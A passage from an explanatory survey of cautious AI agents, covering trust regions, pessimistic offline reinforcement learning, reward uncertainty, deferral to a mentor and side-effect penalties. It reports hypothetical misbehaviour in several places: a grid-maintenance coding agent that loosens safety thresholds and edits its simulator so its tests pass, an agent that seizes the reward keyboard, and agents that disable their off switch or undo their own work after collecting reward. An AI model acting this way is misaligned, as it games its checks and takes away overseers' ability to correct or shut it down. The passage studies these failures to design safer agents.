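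When applied to agents acting in the world, the standard rule has the weakness that it treats any ratio of actual to predicted improvement above 3/4 as a good sign, even a ratio of 50. If an agent expects a deletion to free 1 gigabyte and it frees 50, the agent has probably deleted something it didn't know about. It should take a smaller next step, because a large error in either direction shows that its model is wrong.

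### Limits on how fast a policy changes

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem during training. A training program collects data while the agent follows its current policy, then uses it to estimate how much reward a changed policy would get. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because a very different policy would take the agent into situations that the data hardly covers.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how wrong the estimate can be:

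true reward of the new policy ≥ estimated reward − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] · α².

Here α measures how far the policy has changed, as the largest share of probability that the update moves from some actions to others in any one situation. The number γ, which is below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average is ε.

This guarantee is useful only for tiny changes. With this definition of α, the estimated gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ), so the guaranteed gain falls below zero once α exceeds (1 − γ)/(2γ). If γ is 0.99, that happens when an update moves more than about 0.5% of the probability in any one situation.

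Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average change in the policy, which they measured with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The limit allows larger updates but no longer guarantees that every one is an improvement. Most updates did improve the policy in tests that included simulated swimming and walking robots and Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that such a limit still caps how much worse one update can make the policy.

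Developers of language models use a cruder version of this. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, divides the new probability of each token the model produced by its old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the program stops rewarding further change in that direction. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can restrict the wrong updates. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks further increases, though the model has hardly changed. If a common token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows it, though 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. The paper's method instead limits how much probability moves, and training became more stable and efficient.

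The original 2015 guarantee has also been adapted to language models. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, because an early change alters everything that follows. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the guarantee disappears once an update moves more than about 0.1% of the probability at any token. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from the 2015 guarantee.

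These methods keep the agent's behaviour close to the behaviour that produced the data. They also make a bad update easier to undo, since developers can go back to a saved copy of the policy. But they don't limit how much the agent changes in the world. A policy that differs from the last one by 0.1% can still delete a database in a single call. The distance between policies also doesn't measure harm, so moving 1% of the probability to a harmless typing error counts the same as moving 1% to a destructive command.

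### Robots that look again sooner

A robot that plans its movements in chunks can also take smaller steps by carrying out fewer planned actions before it looks again. In *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set this number according to how much the planned actions change while the policy is generating them. The policy refines random noise into a chunk over several rounds, and the method records the latest estimate of every action after each round. The robot then carries out the actions in order and stops to replan before the first one whose last few estimates vary too much, subject to a minimum and maximum number of actions.

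The researchers tested this on a real robot against fixed horizons of 15 and 40 actions.

| Task | Always 15 actions | Always 40 actions | Adaptive horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 80% in 39.6 s | 53% in 30.4 s | 87% in 34.3 s |
| Stack three cubes | 70% in 67.5 s | 43% in 52.8 s | 77% in 56.0 s |
| Move test tubes | 43% in 80.3 s | 23% in 60.3 s | 53% in 64.3 s |

The longer fixed horizon was faster but failed much more often. The adaptive robot was 14% to 20% faster than the one that always carried out 15 actions per plan, and it succeeded slightly more often on every task. The success rates are consistent with about 30 attempts per task, so the difference in success could be chance. The adaptive robot averaged roughly 30 actions per plan. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from adapting and how much from a better average length without a test of a fixed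 horizon of 30.

In simulation, the method raised success on a set of household tasks from 94.8% to 98.0% and reduced the number of plans per task from 32.6 to 18.6. Two other robot policies also replanned less, but their success rates rose by less than one percentage point. On a test with five tasks in a row, the robot completed 3.9 on average with a fixed horizon. It completed 3.6 to 3.7 when the alarm threshold, a limit on how much guesses could vary, was fixed at any of three values. It reached 4.0 only when the threshold adjusted to recent variation in the same run.

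The guesses varied most when the robot was touching or gripping something. HiPolicy, which speeds up when its entropy is high, depends on the opposite pattern, with entropy lower during precise work. The patterns probably differ because HiPolicy measures how many different movements the robot might choose, while Feng and colleagues measure whether one chosen movement has settled.

Replanning more often can help with some tasks and hurt with others. Ben-Ami and colleagues tested a robot on simulated kitchen tasks, having it replan after every 25 actions or every 50. Replanning every 25 actions worked better for pressing buttons (43% against 32%) and moving objects from place to place (59% against 55%), while replanning every 50 worked better for turning things (31% against 27%). Constant replanning can disrupt a long, smooth movement because each new plan may differ a little from the last.

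Their adaptive method helped most when conditions were moderately unfamiliar. They compared it with a fixed horizon of 10 while moving objects farther and farther from their usual positions. With the smallest shift, both methods succeeded 90% of the time. With the next two shifts, the adaptive method raised success from 55% to 58% and from 34% to 37%. With the largest, the robot mostly failed under either method, succeeding 10% of the time with the fixed horizon and 12% with the adaptive one. Estimating the uncertainty tripled the time needed to produce each plan, from 68 to 204 milliseconds.

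Osa and Ota changed the robot's speed instead of its horizon. Their two-armed robot skips commands to speed up when its successive predictions agree. They compared this with a robot that never skipped commands and one that skipped them at a steady rate, with 30 attempts at each task.

| Task | Never skip | Always skip | Skip when predictions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a box | 100% in 11.1 s | 87% in 7.2 s | 97% in 8.6 s |
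| Stack cases | 100% in 22.2 s | 100% in 12.9 s | 100% in 19.2 s |
| Store a pen | 70% in 38.6 s | 0% | 83% in 34.4 s |

The pen task is the best evidence for slowing down selectively, since the robot that always skipped commands never completed it. But when stacking cases, the adaptive robot took about 50% longer than the one that always skipped, even though both succeeded every time. Disagreement between predictions made it slow down where going faster would have been harmless.

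Slow movement can also cause failures. In an earlier version of the system, the robot stopped moving while it computed each plan, and it stored the pen only 30% of the time. Osa and Ota noticed that the slow fingers often got an unstable grip, so the pen slipped during the handover to the other hand. When the robot planned and moved at the same time, the faster grip was firmer and success rose to 63%. Some actions work only at a certain speed, so an agent that is unsure of them may do better to prepare more carefully than to act slowly.

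### What small steps require

A small step limits the damage only if the agent sees the result before it takes the next one. Suppose an agent is heating a tank that is 10 degrees too cold. It knows the heater's strength, and each minute it supplies half the heat that the thermometer shows is still needed. If the readings are up to date, it warms the tank by 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If they are two minutes old, it adds 5 degrees three times before it sees any change, then another 2.5 before the readings show that the tank has reached the right temperature. The tank has now warmed by 17.5 degrees, and if the agent has no way to cool it, it stays 7.5 degrees too hot.

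If an agent takes three steps of 5 degrees before seeing any result, it has in effect taken one step of 15. It can avoid this by waiting for each result, which takes about three times as long here, or by making smaller adjustments. If it closes a fifth of the gap each minute, it overshoots by only 0.4 degrees, even though its readings are out of date. Feedback from a person may take hours instead of minutes, which makes the problem worse.

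Small steps can also add up to a large change that no single check detects. Suppose a coding agent makes 300 small edits to a website, and each makes pages load 2 milliseconds more slowly. Loading times normally vary by 50 milliseconds, so a quick test after each edit doesn't reveal the slowdown. By the end, every page takes 0.6 seconds longer to load.

Trust regions don't prevent slow drift, because the radius limits each step and not the total distance. Likewise, a limit on policy updates restricts only the change from the previous policy, so a hundred updates that each move 1% of the probability could in principle replace the original behaviour completely. To catch this drift, the agent also has to compare the current state with a record from before its first step, such as the website's loading times before any of the edits.

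## Conservative reinforcement learning

Small steps limit the damage from a bad action. An agent can also make bad actions less likely by counting its uncertainty about an option against that option. Researchers have developed this idea mostly in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from experience how to collect reward, a number its designers assign to events. A robot might earn a point for each metre it travels and lose fifty for each collision. An action's *value* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual, with later rewards normally counting for less. The agent has to estimate these values, and its estimates are worst for actions it has rarely seen.

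*Pessimism* means valuing an action by a low estimate of its worth, set lower the less the agent knows about it. The simplest version is

score = estimated value − λ × uncertainty,

where the designer chooses λ. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes.

| Route | Past trips | Estimated value | Uncertainty | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Courtyard | 30 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
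| Loading bay | 2 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

A robot that relied on its estimates alone would choose the loading bay based on two trips. The pessimistic robot takes the corridor because, if every true value lies within the stated uncertainty of its estimate, the corridor is worth at least 7, while the loading bay could be worth as little as 5.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, explains why this works. The best route's low score is below its true value by at most twice its uncertainty, and the robot picks another route only if that route's low score is at least as high. The robot therefore loses at most twice its uncertainty about the best route, however badly it misjudges the others. The guarantee is strong if the best route is familiar, but if the best route is the loading bay, the robot could lose as much as 10 points by staying in the corridor.

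An agent that can safely try things often adds the uncertainty to the estimate instead of subtracting it. This is called *optimism*, and it leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions so that it can learn about them. Whether to add or subtract depends on whether the mistakes the agent would learn from are acceptable.

### A robot that slows down when unsure

Pessimism slows an agent only if slower actions are available and lead to smaller losses when the agent is unsure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) designed a robot that meets both conditions. It had to learn from camera images which movements end in a collision, and it could learn this only by colliding. Slow collisions do little harm, so the researchers wanted the robot to collide at low speed.

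The robot repeats these steps as it moves:

1. An ensemble of neural networks looks at the camera image and a possible sequence of movements. Each network gives a raw score f, which is higher if it expects a collision.
2. The robot adds λ standard deviations of these scores to their mean and converts the result to a probability p.
3. It multiplies p by the square of its speed and by a fixed weight w, then adds a penalty for falling short of its task.
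4. It does this for every sequence on a fixed list, carries out the first movement of the one with the lowest total, and looks again.

In symbols,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)))

total cost = task penalty + p × w × speed².

The researchers measured disagreement in the raw scores because probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1, which would hide it.

Suppose the robot should travel at 1.6 metres per second, the task penalty is the square of the shortfall, w is 10 and λ is 1. If p doesn't depend on speed, the best speed is 1.6/(1 + 10p). In every row of the table, the networks' mean score is −3, so their average prediction is that a collision is unlikely.

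| Standard deviation of f | Collision probability used | Best speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.19 |

The robot slows down as the networks disagree more, even though their average prediction stays the same. It never stops in this example, because the collision term shrinks with the square of the speed and the task penalty still favors moving forward. Moving slowly is useful during training because the robot keeps collecting the experience that will reduce its uncertainty.

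Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated drone that had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. The drone approached the target speed when it ignored its uncertainty, but it collided at higher speeds during training than when it took uncertainty into account. Setting λ too high slowed its learning, and at large values it never reached the best performance.

Any penalty on speed might have made the drone safer, so the researchers also tried replacing the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 didn't make the drone safer and made it fly worse. A constant of 100 made it much safer but also much worse at the task. The version that tracked uncertainty balanced safety and performance better, because it slowed the drone in some places and let it fly fast in others. This comparison is the best evidence in the experiments that the uncertainty estimate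 itself was useful.

Increasing the weight on collisions without accounting for uncertainty didn't reduce them either. This is probably because the weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of a collision, so even a large weight has little effect when the network wrongly predicts a chance near zero.

The real drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. With uncertainty included, it had far fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it took longer to approach the target speed and ended below its best performance. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. The results therefore depend partly on the pilot's judgment.

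In one experiment, a one-tenth-scale toy car was allowed to crash. The version that accounted for uncertainty had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the version that didn't, and it drove about as fast. By the end of training, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs. The researchers ran each version only twice, so the 13% difference may be due to chance.

Kahn and colleagues warn that the method depends on good uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at full speed. If they are too high, it will be "perpetually scared" and perform poorly, which may have happened to the real drone. Kahn and colleagues also suggest that the drone may have settled into a mediocre way of flying because nothing encouraged it to look for a better one.

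A newer off-road vehicle also adjusts its speed to its uncertainty, in this case about how it will move over the ground. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026), it covered about 3.3 km of varied terrain at an average of 6.2 metres per second, without separate settings for each kind of ground. At one point it slid and was very uncertain about its movement, but it kept its throttle high because the penalty is for hitting obstacles and there were none in its way. Slowing down whenever its uncertainty rose would have wasted time.

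### Learning from a fixed set of records

Kahn's robot could reduce its uncertainty by driving slowly and bumping into things. In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program learns only from records of past behaviour, such as hospital charts or logs from human drivers, and can't try anything new while it learns. The program searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward, so if it greatly overrates an action that rarely appears in the records, it will tend to choose that action, and it can't discover the mistake by trying it. Three methods from 2020 use pessimism to keep the search away from such errors.

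Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ensemble of models to predict what each action will lead to, then train the agent inside these predictions instead of in the real world. They subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

penalised reward = r − λu,

where r is the predicted reward and u is an estimate of how wrong the model is. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy will earn at least as much in the real world as its penalised total in the model. The agent can then safely aim for the highest penalised total.

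The penalty needed for this guarantee can be very large. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step of delay, so a state's value can range from 0 to 100. A model that puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place can overrate the next state by a full point, the most a single step can earn. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate the error from the spread that their models predict. This works in practice but removes the guarantee, because the spread can be smaller than the true error.

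Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, sharply divide all combinations of situation and action into known ones, where they trust the model, and unknown ones. In the model, any unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it keeps receiving a large negative reward. The agent therefore learns to plan around the unknown region. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground, which a HALT state prevents. MOReL still ranked first in 12 of 20 tests, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

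*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, doesn't need a model of the world or a measure of uncertainty. While it learns the value of each action, it pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. For a single decision, the amount it subtracts from an action's value is

α × (how often the new policy takes it ÷ how often the data contains it − 1),

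where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose drivers in the data turned left 90% of the time and right 10%. The program estimates that left is worth 5 and right is worth 7, so the new policy turns right 90% of the time. With α equal to 1, the correction lowers the value of turning right by 8, to −1, and raises the value of turning left by 0.9, to 5.9. The policy will now favour turning left unless the evidence for turning right is much stronger. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is no higher than its true value. Their agents often earned two to five times as much as those trained by earlier methods.

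All three methods steer an agent toward actions like those in the data, which may be fast, so they don't in themselves slow it down. If every driver in the records took a bend at 80 km/h, then 40 km/h is the unfamiliar speed, and a pessimistic agent may take the bend at 80. This is safe if the drivers were competent and the bend hasn't changed.

MOReL's HALT state exists only in the model in which the agent trains, so it doesn't make the finished robot pause either. If the robot enters an unknown situation in the real world, it carries out whatever action its policy gives. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the HALT state doesn't appear in the MOReL researchers' published code, and that the penalty there differs from the one in their paper. To make the robot stop, a designer would have to measure its uncertainty while it works and add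 a rule for what to do when the uncertainty is high.

### Pessimism in 2025 and 2026

Pessimism is still a standard part of offline reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, presents MOPO's penalised reward as the usual way to stop a model from predicting high rewards in regions where it has no data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a mechanism similar to the HALT state, ending the agent's simulated run with no further reward when it enters an unknown region. Ending a run deters an agent only if it expected more reward from continuing. An agent that loses a point every second would do better by ending the run early, so the designer has to choose the value assigned to ending carefully.

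The method also works on real robots. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty to train walking robots entirely from recorded data. They believe they were the first to do this with a learned model and then run the result on a real robot. The disagreement among their five networks rose and fell with the prediction error, so it was a reasonable guide to where the model was wrong.

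The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ at 0.5 or less, the robot earned high rewards in the model by exploiting the model's mistakes, then collided with things or failed to walk at all under real dynamics. With λ at 2 or more, it stayed so close to familiar states that it learned little. The best setting was in between, but a designer may not be able to find it from the records alone, and testing several settings on the real robot loses part of the benefit of learning offline.

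Conservative methods are now often criticised as too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO should in theory only improve on the behaviour in the data, but in practice often fails to match an expert even when the data includes that expert's decisions. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that uncertainty penalties prevent an agent from making full use of what its model has correctly generalised. Its method instead samples from the models that could explain the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also avoids an explicit penalty, and shows that many older methods amount to planning for the worst case within some set of possible worlds. Researchers disagree about how large that set should be, and whether an agent should plan for the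 worst world in it or for all of them together.

### When the reward itself is in doubt

All of these methods assume that the reward is right and the agent is unsure only about what its actions will do. An agent can also be unsure about the reward, which is a form of goal uncertainty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a definitive statement of it.

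In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't cover lava, so if the robot takes the function literally, it drives straight through.

The alternative is for the robot to ask which true rewards would explain Alice's choice. It assumes that

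probability of the written reward, given a true reward ∝ exp(β × the true reward that the written one earns on the test maps),

where β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. The test maps contain no lava, so the right-hand side is the same whether she loves lava or hates it. Her choice tells the robot a lot about grass and nothing about lava.

This uncertainty doesn't protect the robot if it maximises average reward. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10.

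| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava, 4 steps | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it, 8 steps | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average of the possible rewards crosses the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava made no difference. Only a robot that gives extra weight to bad possibilities takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of several sampled reward functions. The robot reliably avoided the lava on simple maps, but it did less well when a classifier first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

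Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, and the choice determines whether an unsure robot stops. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to zero under every possible reward, staying put is always worth zero. Any other plan might be worth less, so a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If the designer instead sets the value of the average behaviour on the test maps to zero, the robot tries to do something familiar. The second choice worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the new maps were similar to the old ones and usually had a familiar path. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, lists both the worst case and comparison with a baseline as ways to plan.

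Planning for the worst case can rule out good options. In the table, it rules out the lava even if the unfamiliar ground turns out to be worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

A low average weight can also produce caution. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated ground robot on human driving that was almost entirely on asphalt and included no mud. A standard method gave mud a weight of zero, which ranked it above grass. The new method was supposed to give a terrain the lowest possible weight if the robot's uncertainty about it exceeded a threshold, and the average weight otherwise.

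| Test | Share of the route in mud, standard method | Share of the route in mud, new method | Change in path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 3% longer |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 63% longer |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 2% shorter |

These figures are for the version that started with no preference among terrains. Its uncertainty about mud was 0.981, below the threshold of 0.99, so the worst-case rule never took effect. The robot avoided mud because the possible weights ran from −2 to 1, which makes an unknown terrain look bad on average. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass. In the tests, the robot steered around the danger instead of slowing down, although the detour made its trip much longer in the second test.

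### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with deferral. Their agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe, and who can choose an action whenever the agent hands over the decision. At each step, the agent does the following:

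1. It assigns a probability to every world-model on a (possibly infinite) list. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any series of actions.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β.
3. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of those models.
4. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

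Suppose the three most probable models have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 8%. A new plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, and a routine plan would earn 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. With β at 85%, the agent considers only the first two models and favours the new plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With β at 95%, it considers all three and favours the routine plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that is simple enough for its models to detect, even if nobody tells it which events are bad.

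The proof depends on the agent's list of world-models including a pessimistic one for any event that has never happened, such as the destruction of a city. This model matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against it before the event. If β is high enough to keep this model among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent will choose a different plan or defer.

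The same argument applies to harmless events. A cure for a disease is also unprecedented, and a pessimistic model predicts zero reward after it too. The agent may therefore have to leave every new kind of action to its mentor, at least the first time.

The required β can also be extremely high. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the starting probability of the gloomy model. If that model starts with a probability of one in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.99999%. It helps to let the mentor act for a long time first, because the true model and its gloomy copies become more probable as other models fail.

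The main objection is that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may defer forever. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised it in response to a forum post by Cohen, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). Shah doubts that one general rule can exclude every catastrophe and still leave an agent useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Cohen concedes much of this in the post. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could trust it. The objection also has some support from experiments by Gaskett in 2003, cited by Cohen and Hutter, in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

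The theorem rules out permanent deferral, but it doesn't limit how long deferral can last. For any β below 1, the probability of deferring approaches zero, provided that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy. Deferral that lasts a thousand years would still satisfy the theorem, and Cohen and Hutter know of no time limit for any agent in such a general setting.

They also argue that a pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In a simple example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. In the real world, they expect an agent that is 99% pessimistic to use any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and they think people often miss such patterns. This is plausible, but the safety guarantee may require far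 more than 99% pessimism, so the arguments for usefulness and safety may apply to different agents.

Cohen answers that a much lower β may prevent some of the worst behaviour. Suppose an agent gets its reward when an operator types a number on a keyboard. It might consider two explanations, that the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or that it depends only on which keys someone presses. Seizing the keyboard is an excellent plan under the second explanation but a terrible one under the first, because the operator would object. A pessimistic agent that considers both will leave the keyboard alone. The first explanation is ordinary and should have a fair share of the probability, so β can be much lower than the gloomy models require. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and don't claim to have settled the matter.

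Nobody can run the ideal agent except with very simple sets of models, and a practical approximation might lose the guarantees. The guarantee covers only actions that cause an event immediately. An action that makes a disaster likely next year counts as a separate event, possibly one too complex for the agent's models to detect. Deferring to the mentor doesn't prevent mistakes the mentor would also make.

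## Penalties for side effects

A pessimistic agent avoids a risk only if at least one of the rewards it considers covers that risk, and most goals cover very little. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for crossing a room and loses 1 for each step. A vase stands on the straight path, and walking round it takes two extra steps. The robot loses no points for breaking the vase, so it scores 2 points more by knocking it over than by walking round it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning that such an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

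The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its stated goal neither requires nor forbids. The designer could penalize damage to vases, but would then need to do the same for lamps, cats and everything else in the room. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a highly capable coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

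An *impact penalty* charges the agent for change in general, so the designer doesn't have to list every bad change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this score at each step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the room before the robot moved. The function d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and the weight β sets how much that deviation matters. If breaking something loses 10 points and a detour around a vase loses only 2, the robot takes the detour. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette that earns 50 points, because the reward exceeds the penalty.

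### Measuring impact in a room with a box

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, depends on which states the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The number γ is at most 1, and lower values give less credit for states that take a long time to reach. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states s:

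d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a robot in a room four squares wide and four squares long can push a box but not pull it. The box can be on any of 16 squares and the robot on any of the other 15, which makes 240 states. While the box is on one of the four middle squares, the robot can reach all 240. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can't get behind it and can only slide it along that wall, which leaves 4 × 15 = 60 states. Once the box is in a corner, the robot can't move it, which leaves 15.

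| Where the box ends up | States the robot can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another middle square | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| In a corner | 15 | 1 | 0.94 |

These figures are for γ = 1 and a baseline with the box in the middle. *Unreachability* is a simpler measure that records only whether the robot could restore the baseline.

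Now suppose the robot starts just below the box and has to reach the square the box is on. It can push the box up against the wall, which takes one move, or walk round and push the box sideways to another middle square, which takes three. The robot gets 50 points for arriving and loses 1 per move, so with the penalty included, the quick way scores 49 − 0.75β and the slow way scores 47. The robot takes the slow way if β is above about 2.7.

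Unreachability would work equally well here, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid pushing a box that is already against a wall into a corner. Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness in a grid where the robot had to push a box aside to reach its goal and couldn't fully undo either push. The robot took the short route and wedged the box in a corner when the penalty used unreachability, but took the longer route and left the box movable when the penalty used relative reachability.

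*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures impact by how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't actually pursue. For each goal i, Q_i is the most the agent could earn toward that goal after a given action. Turner and colleagues define

penalty = Σ |Q_i(after the action) − Q_i(after doing nothing)|

score = reward − λ × penalty / scale,

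where λ is the weight and the scale is the sum of the Q_i after doing nothing.

Suppose the robot in the room has three auxiliary goals: return the box to its first square, put the box in the top left corner, and stand in the bottom right corner. Each goal is worth 1 point if the robot can still achieve it. If the robot does nothing, it can still achieve all three, so the scale is 3. Pushing the box against the top wall rules out the first goal, for a penalty of 1/3 before weighting. Pushing it into the top right corner rules out the first two, for a penalty of 2/3.

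Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and the agent still avoided side effects in small grids. In one grid with a crate, five random goals were enough. Their explanation is that a stuck crate or a broken machine interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP also penalises gains. A more capable agent could do more good, but penalising gains can deter an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In Turner and colleagues' test of this case, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch. The agent penalised for any change left the switch alone, provided it could plan several steps ahead.

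### Choosing a baseline

Choosing a baseline is easy here because the box stays where the robot leaves it. If the world also changes by itself, each of the usual baselines can produce bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares with | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stopping changes that other people make |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own work after collecting the reward |
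| Inaction from the present step | The world if the agent skips only this action | Leaving earlier damage to run its course |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt to keep it from being eaten.

In another grid, the belt carries a vase toward a drop, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty behaved almost perfectly in this grid and well most of the time in the sushi grid, so the penalties created these problems.

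Comparing with inaction from the present step avoids both problems, because the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it. But the agent then has to predict delayed effects. If it puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, a comparison made at that later step misses the break, because the vase would have broken then even if the agent had done nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent simulate the future twice, once after its action and once after doing nothing, and compare the two.

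Even with accurate predictions, this baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. They consider the choice of baseline an unsolved problem, because a good one would encourage the agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

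Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

### Whether a penalty slows the agent

Neither measure penalizes speed. The robot in the room took three moves instead of one because the gentler route was longer, but in another room it might have been shorter. A penalty usually makes an agent choose a different plan or do nothing. Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a reward of 10 and an impact of 2, or follow a reckless plan with a reward of 12 and an impact of 10.

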